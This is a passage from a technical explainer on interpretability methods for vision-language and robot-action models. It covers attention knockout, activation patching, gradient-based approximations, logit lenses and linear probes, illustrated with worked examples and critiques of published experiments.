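| Actions can't read any text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Actions can't read the instruction | 86.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Actions can't read the opening marker and newline | 57.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Images and text can't read each other | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
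| Both: images and text separated, actions can't read text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

On LIBERO-10, blocking attention between the images and the text reduced the success rate to zero. When the researchers also blocked the actions from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%. This second block should not have helped if missing information had caused the failures. The most likely explanation is that text tokens that had never attended to the images were in an abnormal state and disrupted the actions. The zero therefore doesn't measure how much the robot needs images and text to interact.

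On the Goal tasks, the extra cut did not help. The action tokens could go without attending to the text only when image and text tokens could attend to each other. The image tokens probably carried information from the instruction to the action tokens, which is possible because attention between images and text runs in both directions in π0.5.

The marker that opens the text and the newline after the instruction have no meaning, yet on LIBERO-10 blocking them lowered performance by 36.0 points, compared with 7.5 for blocking the instruction. They may be relay tokens. But opening markers are also typical attention sinks, and blocking a sink with a large weight sharply raises all the other weights. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

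OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every task when the actions could not read the text. When they could not read the images, it succeeded in 1% to 44% of attempts, compared with 58% to 75.5% normally. Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapses were specific to the routes they had cut, because some other cuts did almost nothing. Blocking the newline in OpenVLA, for example, lowered its success rate by 0.4 points on average. This is only a partial control, because an image takes up many more tokens than a newline. In a task of many movements, a slight disturbance may also lead to failure.

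Similar caution applies when researchers use knockout to confirm a theory. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) estimated how much of the information that predicts an answer is available only from the image tokens, only from the question tokens, from either, or only from both together (synergy). In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, about 80% of this information was available only from the question tokens, which they interpret as the model translating visual evidence into language. They predicted that stopping the question from reading the image would keep information in the image tokens, increase synergy, and raise the total.

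Wu and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.6-7B with six kinds of question. All three predictions held for only two of them, choosing a relation and a logical question about objects. For choosing a relation, the information trapped in the image rose by 18%, but only from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, and they warn against taking the absolute values literally. For choosing a category, two of their tables give different values for synergy without the cut, 3.30 and 3.50 bits. Synergy was 3.37 bits after the cut, so whether it rose or fell depends on the table. These results are weak evidence for the theory. An increase in estimated information also does not show whether the model answered better or worse.

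### When a cut changes nothing

Osaka and colleagues take a zero loss in accuracy to show only that cutting a particular connection at a particular point did not change overall accuracy on the examples tested. The image information may still have been present, and the model may still have used it.

One reason is that changes in individual answers can cancel out. When Testa and colleagues cut attention from the instruction to the video, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on 1,600 spatial pairs rose by only 0.06 points, but 8.19% of its choices changed. Of these roughly 131 changes, about 66 went from wrong to right and 65 from right to wrong. The cut clearly affected the model, but reporting only accuracy would miss this. Some of these answers may have been close calls that any small disturbance would change, so the share of changed answers also needs to be compared with the share under a random cut.

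Another reason is the redundancy that Kadem and Zheng describe, where either of two routes is enough. Salazar and colleagues found that a model naming coloured shapes lost no accuracy when they stopped only the last token or only the question from reading the image. Accuracy fell from 100% to 24.5% without any image, so the model did need it. A researcher therefore has to cut both routes together, as Ge and colleagues did with the green chair, and then compare the result with a random cut of the same size to check that the loss isn't just from disturbing the model.

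Small samples can also hide an effect. In the test by Abhinandan and colleagues, which used 250 items, the loss of 5.6 points had a 95% interval from 2.0 to 9.6 points. A test of that size could easily show no loss when the true loss is two or three points.

A null result can be evidence against a specific claim. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B answered about as well when the last token gave the image no attention. Low attention from the last token to the image is therefore not enough to explain a wrong answer in that model on those tasks, though researchers have often blamed it for visual errors and some have tried to fix them by increasing that attention.

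## Activation patching

Knockout shows which connections a model can do without, but not what information a connection carries. Activation patching tests this by copying hidden states from one run into another and checking whether the output changes to match. Salazar and colleagues used it to find the routes that information normally takes from image to answer in Qwen3-VL, including a direct route that had seemed unused in knockout tests. Researchers also call the method causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

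### Three runs and a recovered share

Activation patching takes three runs. Suppose a researcher has a picture of a blue banana and a copy in which the banana is yellow, and asks the model "What colour is this banana?" in every run. In the clean run, the model receives the blue banana, and the researcher saves its hidden states. In the corrupted run, it receives the yellow banana. "Corrupted" means only that the input no longer supports the clean answer. In the patched run, the model also receives the yellow banana, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state of one token at one layer with the saved state from the clean run. The clean run is called the donor and the corrupted run is called the recipient.

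To measure the effect, researchers often use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before the softmax. Let $D$ be the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "yellow". The recovered share is

$$R=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With these made-up numbers, it comes to $(1-(-2))/(3-(-2))=0.6$:

| Run | Logit of "blue" | Logit of "yellow" | $D$ |
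|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Patched | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The patch closed 60% of the gap, enough to change the answer to "blue". A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The share is negative if the patch pushes the answer further towards "yellow", and greater than 1 if it overshoots the clean result. The denominator is the total effect of changing the picture. If it is close to zero, there is almost no gap to close.

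Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every layer and many tokens and plot the shares as a heat map. Unlike a bright cell in an attention map, a bright cell here marks an intervention that changed the output. The model may still have worked out the colour at an earlier layer, because a state copied at layer 20 contains the results of all the layers before it, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

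### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The banana example copies a good state into a bad run, which tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the clean answer. A researcher can also copy a state from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run, which tests whether the original state was necessary for the answer "blue". The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two components, A and B, that both feed into a third:

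| What the third component needs | Restoring A alone in a bad run | Breaking A alone in a good run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either A or B | Answer restored | No effect |

Suppose two components, A and B, carry information relevant to the model's answer. If the model needs both, restoring A's clean activation in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because B is still corrupted. If either one is enough, corrupting A in a clean run doesn't change the answer, because B still works. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This can be wrong, since A may hold half of what the model needs.

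In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the token "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", but restoring only the head or one of the words does not. Breaking any one of the four loses the answer. Restoring therefore finds a point that all the needed information passes through, while breaking also finds the parts that lead to it.

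Placing green on the tokens that lacked it, to see whether the brown chair turns green, is a restoring test.

### Why copying a whole layer shows nothing

Let $H^{(\ell)}$ be the table of all the tokens' hidden states after layer $\ell$. Each layer computes its output from the previous table alone, so $H^{(\ell+1)}=F_{\ell+1}(H^{(\ell)})$, where $F_{\ell+1}$ stands for everything that layer $\ell+1$ does. If a researcher replaces the whole table with the donor's, then

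$$F_{\ell+1}\big(H^{(\ell)}_{\text{donor}}\big)=H^{(\ell+1)}_{\text{donor}}$$

and the same happens at every later layer. The patched run must give the donor's output, and the recovered share is 1 whichever layer the researcher chose. Only a patch that leaves some of the recipient's states in place can show where the information is.

This argument holds only if all the input enters before the patched layer. In models with DeepStack, image features also enter at later layers, and in models with cross-attention, text tokens can attend to the image again at later layers. After a whole-layer patch in these models, the recipient's image can still affect the output unless the researcher replaces the later features too.

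The results at both ends of a sweep follow from similar reasoning. Before the first layer, the words of the question have the same states in both runs, so copying them changes nothing. The image tokens contain the entire difference, so copying all of them is the same as swapping the input image. After the last layer, the model computes its next word from the last token alone, so copying that token's state always gives a share of 1. The sweep is informative between these ends, where the effect moves from the image tokens to the last token, sometimes through other tokens.

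An image swap is a good first test because it needs no access to the model's hidden states. Xiong and colleagues used this test when they edited chest X-rays and kept only the questions whose answers changed. If a model answers "yellow" for two bananas of different colours, the colour in the picture isn't determining the answer, and the researcher needs a different donor, such as a run with the same picture and another prompt.

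### Noise, similar images and edited images

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first activation patching tool for a vision-language model. The researchers tested it on BLIP, which encodes an image as 577 vectors and feeds them to its question encoder through cross-attention. Using questions about colours, they multiplied these vectors by random noise, then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring a state had much effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder. They suggested that the image might not matter until the final layers, or that those layers might override weaker effects from earlier ones.

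The noise may also have affected this result. Palit and colleagues chose its strength by hand after trying values from 0.1 to 30, because too little noise made recovery trivial and too much made it impossible. The average recovered share did not fall steadily as the noise grew, and it was negative at a few settings.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to corrupt words in the input, adding noise to them or replacing them with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". In a search for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise gave a peak in the middle layers two to five times higher than replacement. Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disturbs the model. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads of the smaller GPT-2 normally put 0.58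 of their attention on "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made these heads attend to "John" instead, in an otherwise normal pattern. Adding noise to that word split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide them brought back the correct answer fully after replacement (a recovered share of 1.04), but only about halfway after noise (0.49).

Replacing a word is easier than replacing part of a picture. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) paired photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and asked BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 to choose between the two options. The feed-forward steps in the middle layers had large effects with these pairs, whereas only the last layer stood out with noise, much as in the BLIP study. Pairs made by using an image generator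 to repaint part of a picture gave nearly the same pattern as the photographs. Golovanevsky and colleagues support the use of image pairs by noting that earlier work on text models also pointed to the middle layers. That is suggestive, though nobody knows independently which layers should matter.

Two photographs of different animals on grass also differ in background and pose, so in *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edited a single object, attribute or relation within one picture. A language model wrote a changed version of each question, for example replacing "red" with "green", then a segmentation tool outlined the relevant region and an image editor repainted it. They checked the edited images by hand and discarded about 10%, because the edit had failed or had altered something else. In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, objects mattered mostly in layers 5–10, and attributes and relations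 in layers 9–15.

Wang and colleagues also kept only questions that the model answered correctly for the original picture and wrongly for the edited one. This leaves a gap for patching to recover in every example, but it selects cases in which the model was using the edited property. The layer ranges therefore describe how these models process a colour when they use it. They can't show what happens when a model ignores the colour, which is the case a diagnosis usually concerns.

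The choice of corruption also determines which property patching can trace, since patching traces only what differs between the two runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Replacing it with the same sentence in Italian finds where the model represents the language, while replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds where it represents the landmark. Similarly, replacing the banana image with a yellow banana traces the colour, and replacing it with a blue car traces the object. Random noise over the whole image disrupts all these properties at once, so a recovered answer doesn't show which one the restored state carried.

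### Patching the object or its surroundings

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* that patching only the tokens that cover an object can miss most of the information a model stores about the object's position. They gave five models pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

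The first experiment patched only the last token, using a donor with different colours and a question about a different position. Suppose the original picture has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the question asks for the colour of the left square. The donor picture has a black square on the right, and its question asks for the colour of that square. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the donor's last token at layers 0–19 left the answer at "red". At layers 20–22 the answer became "blue", the colour on the right of the original picture, and from layer 23 it became "black". So the copied state carried the position of the square at layers 20–22 and its colour from layer 23. High attention to the square in a single run could not show which of the two the state carried.

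Cui, Prakash and colleagues then looked in the image tokens for the source of the position information. The original picture had a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, and a second picture had them swapped. They replaced each square's states in the original with those of the same-coloured square in the second picture. The colours stayed in place, but each square now had states from the opposite side. If those states encode position, the model should now answer "blue" when asked about the left.

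Copying only the tokens of the squares did not reliably change the answer. Copying them together with the surrounding strips of background changed it to "blue", whether the researchers did this before the language model's first layer or at any layer up to about 24. Each square covered 2×2 tokens and the strips were four tokens wide, so the second patch was much larger and would disrupt the model more. But disruption alone would be unlikely to favour blue, the one colour we would expect if the patch had exchanged the squares' positions. The vision encoder seems to spread information about an object's position over the background around it. A heat map that highlighted those strips would look wrong to a person.

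The squares' own tokens can carry position too. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the position information from the vision encoder, accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Patching only the squares then did change the answer, at layers 11–20. The language model had apparently computed the order itself, as a backup that the object patch had not revealed in the normal model.

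They also tested the idea on 2,687 photographs by strengthening the position signal in all image tokens at once. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, and the change corrected 54.5% of its errors, compared with 13.1% for a random change. These figures are probably somewhat too high because they chose the strength separately for each photograph, but the gains persisted when they chose it on a separate set.

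A single token can be too small a unit to patch, even when the researcher wants a map of the image. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) copy the states of one image patch at a time into a run on a blank picture, and measure the patch's importance by the resulting score for a class such as "cat". Copying one token often transferred too little, so they included its neighbours. They also stopped copying about two thirds of the way through the layers, because later states mix in the rest of the scene. On a standard test that deletes or reveals parts of the image in order of importance, their maps scored 41.5 for the image model CLIP, compared with 4.8 for attention rollout and 31.0 for the best competing method. Another method did slightly better on one of the four models. The test is an odd choice, since Izadi and colleagues argue that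 deletion underrates patches whose evidence is repeated elsewhere.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) report in *Where To Look?* that the tokens with the largest effects in vision encoders barely coincide with the object. In CLIP, the correlation between a token's recovered share and its overlap with a box around the object was only 0.062. But their overlap measure, which Xiong and colleagues used for whole regions, is doubtful for single patches, because a patch lying wholly inside a box 20 times its size scores just 0.05. One token they present as misplaced has a recovered share of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, which is about what a token in the middle of the object would get. The finding may still be partly right, since several other influential tokens had no overlap at all. The kind of corruption mattered here too, as the strongest token in Qwen-2.5 had an average recovered share of 0.54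 with noise and 0.80 with blur.

### Components behind objects that are not there

Vision-language models sometimes report objects that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in five models. They used 1,000 questions from POPE about absent objects that often appear in similar scenes. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored the output of one attention or feed-forward step at a time and measured the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

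They compared these effects between questions that the model had answered correctly and questions on which it had hallucinated. Components with clearly larger effects on correct answers form what they call the grounding pathway, and those with larger effects on hallucinations form the hallucination pathway:

| Model | Components tested | Grounding | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 |
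| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 80 | 11 | 20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 |

The components overlapped heavily in what they did. Restoring a whole pathway had, on average, only 0.32 times the effect of restoring each of its components separately and adding up the results. For example, if three components each raise the logit difference by 1 on their own but only by 1 together, the ratio is 0.33. Adding up the separate effects would therefore overestimate the pathway's effect.

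Liu and colleagues also found that restoring grounding components usually pushed the model towards the right answer on questions it had answered correctly, and towards the wrong answer on its hallucinations. They conclude that on the hallucinations these components had come to encode the model's expectations instead of the image. But the clean run on a hallucinated question is itself wrong, so restoring any component that carries information from that run should push the output towards the wrong answer. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about why the model erred, though it isn't automatic, since the hallucination pathway did not show it consistently. Finding the cause of an error requires a donor run that produced the correct answer.

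Their suppression test is more persuasive. They scaled down the outputs of the hallucination components and tested the models on 400 other questions. Hallucinations fell by up to 76% in Llama and by 40% in LLaVA, where the drop was from 5.0% to 3.0%, or at most eight questions. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Scaling down the same number of random components tended to increase hallucinations slightly, and removing the grounding components reduced accuracy to chance. Fewer false "yes" answers should raise accuracy, so wherever accuracy fell, the model must also have lost some correct answers. A general shift towards "no" may therefore explain part of the improvement.

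The same suppression reduced errors about relations between objects by 36–47% in three of the five models, but it meaningfully reduced errors about attributes such as colour in only two. So a component that contributes to a model inventing objects may have no effect on whether it gets a real object's colour wrong.

### Robot instructions and a cheaper approximation

Patching gets expensive because every measurement needs its own run. The component sweep of Liu and colleagues took between two and 18 hours per model. Trying every image token at every layer of Qwen2-VL-7B would take 4,032 patched runs for a single picture of 144 tokens. Neel Nanda's 2023 post *Attribution Patching* therefore proposed estimating the effects from gradients:

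$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\nabla_{a}M$$

Here $a$ is the hidden state or component output to patch, $M$ is the measure of the output, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients, give estimates for every layer and token.

The gradient-based estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate from the corrupted state to the clean one. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes on positive ones unchanged, and its input is −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Restoring the clean input raises the output from 0 to 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure in which the estimate misses components that matter. They recommend using it to choose candidates,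 then testing those with real patching.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods on the robot models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. From recorded demonstrations of the LIBERO-10 tasks they took 10,000 moments, kept the camera images, and altered the instruction in one of five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "apple" with "fruit"
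- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that was not in the scene
- deleting the instruction

The metric was the distance between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. According to the gradient estimate, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T the effect was almost the same as that of using a synonym.

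The estimates correlated closely with real patching for GR00T (0.946), but for π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, no better than chance. For π0.5, reversing a direction had the largest estimated positive effect of any change, but real patching showed a negative effect. The estimates are therefore not much use for ranking π0.5's layers, although Wulff and Cangelosi still see the same broad pattern of sensitive early layers. A researcher can't know in advance which of these two cases a new model will resemble.

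Even the exact results show only that the instruction influences the movement. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly went right when told "right" would count as disturbed, just like one that made a useless movement. They say the experiment doesn't test whether the models interpret the instruction correctly.

### Mixed states, backups and the choice of measure

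In the banana example, the patched run contains image tokens from a yellow banana and one state from a blue one, a combination that no single picture produces. The output could change because this mixture is unusual. Swapped inputs reduce this problem compared with noise or zeros but don't remove it, and controls help detect it. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, copied a run's states back into the same run, which should change nothing, and also copied states from unrelated examples. States from matched donors corrected about 23% of LLaVA's wrong agreements with false statements. The paper's account of where this happened is less reliable, because it refers to cross-attention layers, which LLaVA doesn't have.

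Patching can also understate a component's effect, because the model may compensate when a researcher breaks that component. In the GPT-2 task with John and Mary, disabling a head that copies the right name makes another head take over. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in one study such backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. A head that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer would then seem to add only 0.6. The measured effect is smaller but usually still visible, unless the researcher checks only whether the answer changed.

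The choice of measure can also create or hide effects. Suppose "blue" and "yellow" are the only possible answers and a patch raises $D$ by 2. If $D$ started at −5, the probability of "blue" rises from 0.7% to 4.7%. If it started at −1, the probability rises from 27% to 73%. A map of probabilities would show a weak effect in the first case and a strong one in the second, though the patch changed $D$ by the same amount in both. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when the answer flips, and the whole effect is then attributed to the patch that flipped it.

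Measuring effects by probability can also miss harmful components. Earlier research had found a head in GPT-2 that works against the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, that name had a probability of only 0.03, so the head could lower it by at most 0.03, too little to stand out. The head did stand out when they measured the logit difference.

The logit difference can also improve when a patch only damages the model, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at several measures even though they trust this one most. If a patch damages the model in the banana example so that "blue" and "yellow" both end up with a logit of 3, $D$ rises from −2 to 0. The recovered share is then 0.4, although the patch supplied no information about the colour. The damage is visible in the separate logits, because the logit of "blue" fell from 4 to 3.

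## Probing and layer-by-layer readouts

Reading hidden states takes less compute than patching them, because one run yields the states of every token at every layer. A researcher can train a probe to predict a property of the input from the states, or use the model's output step to turn a middle layer's state into words. Neither method changes the run, so both give only limited evidence about what caused an error.

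### Building a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image generator's hidden states encode that a plain reference image is red. To build a linear probe, the most common kind, the researcher would:

1. Run the model on many reference images and save the hidden state of one reference token, or the average over all of them, at one layer.
2. Label each state 1 if its image was red and 0 if it was not.
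3. Train a linear classifier on most of the states.
4. Measure its accuracy on states from images outside the training set.
5. Repeat all this at every layer.

The classifier calculates

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $p$ is the estimated probability that the image was red. Training chooses the vector $w$ and the number $b$. With $w=(2,-1)$, $b=-1$ and $h=(1.5,0.5)$, the sum $w\cdot h+b$ is 1.5 and $p$ is about 0.82. The probe therefore looks at the state along a single direction, $w$.

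The fourth step matters because hidden states have thousands of entries. A linear classifier can almost always separate 400 states of 4,096 entries perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy on the training set means little. The test images must also differ clearly from the training images. In the chair test of Ge and colleagues, each colour appears in 40 requests with the same reference image, so a random split would put nearly identical states on both sides. Holding out whole shades of red would be a better test. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes language models for the direction of cause and effect, similarly keeps each question and its reversed version on the same side of the split.

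Accuracy also needs a baseline. With eight equally common colours, a probe that always answers "not red" is right 87.5% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on red images and its accuracy on the others, is only 50%.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. To predict the next word, a language model normalises the last layer's hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with the state $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

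$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 continues "We train GPT-3, an aut". The top prediction is "oreceptor" at earlier layers and changes to the correct "oregressive" at later ones.

This works because each layer adds to the existing state, so a direction that means "red" at the output often means something similar a few layers earlier. But this isn't guaranteed. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the lens would show nonsense. Suppose the output step scores "green" by a state's first entry and "brown" by its second, and a middle layer holds $(0.2, 1)$. The logit lens would rank "brown" above "green". But if the remaining layers turn that state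 into $(1, -0.2)$, the model will answer "green".

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed training a correction for each layer. In 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates the correction from the model itself:

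$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$J_\ell$ describes how a small change in the state at layer $\ell$ changes the final state, averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Even the corrected readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

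In a vision-language model, a researcher can apply either lens to the image tokens to get words for each patch. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied both lenses to a photograph of a dog on grass, using a language model with 743 billion parameters. Under the logit lens, "dog" became the top word on the dog's patches only in the middle layers, which suggested that the language model was doing the recognition. Under the Jacobian lens, the patches read as "dog" from layer 12. One photograph is little evidence, but it shows that information may exist in earlier layers than the one where the logit lens first shows the word.

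The logit lens also misses a lot of the information in image tokens. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares image tokens with the hidden states of words in about three million captions and uses the closest matches as descriptions. Across 15 models, an automatic judge rated these descriptions meaningful for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The judge also accepted descriptions of things elsewhere in the picture, so a description rated meaningful may not match the token's own patch.

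Two smaller problems also affect these readouts. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) found that the same uninformative words ranked near the top for many different images, so they subtracted the average state of ordinary photographs to bring out what was particular to each image. A lens that looks up single tokens can miss a concept whose name the tokenizer splits into several. In Qwen3-VL, for example, "bicycle" without a space before it becomes "b" and "icycle".

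Krojer and colleagues describe the logit lens as an unsupervised version of linear probing. A probe learns the best direction for "red" at each layer, while the lens always uses the row for "red" in the model's output matrix. A probe can therefore detect colours that the lens misses, and properties that no single word names, such as whether one object is to the left of another. But because a probe is trained on labels, it may instead learn a feature that correlates with them.

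### Readable and used

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Yonatan Belinkov reviewed this old criticism of probing in 2022, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying a model's internals, repeats it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes. The model counted perfectly and gave its answer from a special summary token. At each layer, they trained linear probes to read the count and patched states between pictures with different numbers of shapes.

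In the middle layers, a probe could decode the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token there did not change the answer, probably because later layers were still writing to it. Patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. In those layers, probes could also decode the count from the image patches covered by shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching their activations did not change the answer.

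In this toy model, a state could also affect the answer without giving a high probe score. Probes in the middle layers read the count poorly from the shapes' patches. Yet when the researchers took a shape that appeared in both pictures and copied its state from a picture of two shapes into a picture of one, the answer changed from 1 to 2. When the donor picture had three shapes, copying one shape's state raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The state may therefore have held a partial count, which a probe trained to read the exact total would miss. The patching results come from 20 pairs of pictures.

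### Controls for probes

A probe with many parameters may memorise. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. For a probe of grammar, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, hypothetical scores of 95% on the real task and 90% on the control would be weaker evidence that the model encodes grammar than scores of 90% and 60%.

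Researchers can also restrict the probe, for example by making it linear or giving it only one number per state. A restriction doesn't help if the labels correlate with something trivial, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, which asked whether multimodal models use visual information to solve text-only problems. They trained a linear probe on Chameleon-7B, a unified model, to distinguish problems about following directions from problems about true-or-false expressions. The probe was 100% accurate at every layer, because the first kind contains "left" and "forward" and the second contains "True" and "and".

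For the direction problems alone, they then had probes predict whether the walk ended ahead of the start or behind it. Across ten models, the probes were 82.5% to 90.4% accurate, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. The probe for Emu3, another unified model, reached 90.4%, although Emu3 answered only 12–18% of the same problems correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had the information but failed to use it. However, the probe's best score for Emu3 came from the first layer, where it may have relied on cues in the wording instead of a position the model had worked out.

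An erasure test goes further, because it changes the model. If $v$ is the probed direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher removes the state's component along it and lets the run continue:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

For $h=(5,0)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$, the component along $v$ is 3 and the new state is $(3.2,-2.4)$, which is orthogonal to $v$. If the model was using the property, removing $v$ should worsen behaviour that depends on it. Removing a random direction should do less harm, and removing $v$ should do less harm to unrelated tasks. Another direction may encode the same property, so Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained new probes and erased their directions.

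*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many simpler features, to test parts of a probe separately. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. A probe can thus combine information the model uses with information it doesn't.

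If erasing a direction changes nothing, the researcher may have estimated the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues at first found no effect in Chameleon-30B at 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They had estimated the direction without passing images through the model in the normal way. When they passed the images through normally, they got a different direction. Removing it in a block of middle layers reduced accuracy on the direction problems from 57.6% to 24.0%, while accuracy on the true-or-false problems stayed at about 55%.

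### The BAGEL result

Zhang and colleagues tested BAGEL's routes for understanding and for generating images separately. For the understanding route, they took the difference between the average text state and the average image state at each layer, and tested it as a possible carrier of spatial information. The probe received one number per problem, the component of the last prompt token along this direction, and had to tell direction problems from true-or-false ones. Guessing would give 50%. It did best in the last three layers:

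| Layer | Accuracy | Standard deviations above 22 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.1% | 1.52 |
| 26 | 73.6% | 1.33 |
| 27 | 72.9% | 2.65 |

This shows that the direction holds some information about which problem the model is reading. That information may not be spatial, because the problems also differ in vocabulary. The accuracy is clearly higher than with random directions only at layer 27, so the accuracy at the other two layers is not specific to this direction.

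The researchers then removed 30% of the component along this direction at layers 21–27. The control tasks lost 7.3 percentage points more than the spatial tasks, which is within the range expected by chance. Removing 50% also gave no reliable difference. This counts against the idea that the direction is a separate channel for spatial reasoning, because weakening such a channel would hurt spatial tasks most. However, partial removal is a weaker test than full erasure. After a 30% removal, components of 4 and 2 become 2.8 and 1.4, so a later layer could still tell them apart.

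Finally, they simultaneously removed the 16 directions along which text and image states differed most. Spatial accuracy fell by 19.7 points and control accuracy by 32.3. These directions therefore affect the model's answers, but the damage was general, since the control tasks lost more accuracy than the spatial ones. BAGEL might still use spatial information in those 16 directions, mixed with information that every task needs, and this experiment can't separate the two.

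The same kind of test gave a positive result in BAGEL's generation route. Removing half of the component along one direction hurt spatial tasks 16.8 points more than control tasks, and none of 22 random directions produced as large a gap. The method can therefore find a selective effect in this model, which makes the null result for the understanding route more informative. The same removal also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 53.6 points, so the direction was not purely spatial.

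### Probes in fault-finding

For the brown chair, a probe most directly tests the first of the four possible faults, that the model never encoded the colour. If a probe trained on other images can read green from the reference tokens in the failed runs, that fault becomes unlikely and the other three become more likely. Probes on the text and noise tokens can narrow the search, and patching can then test the place where the colour stops being readable. By contrast, probes that predict whether an answer is correct, such as those of Mann and colleagues, do not identify what went wrong.

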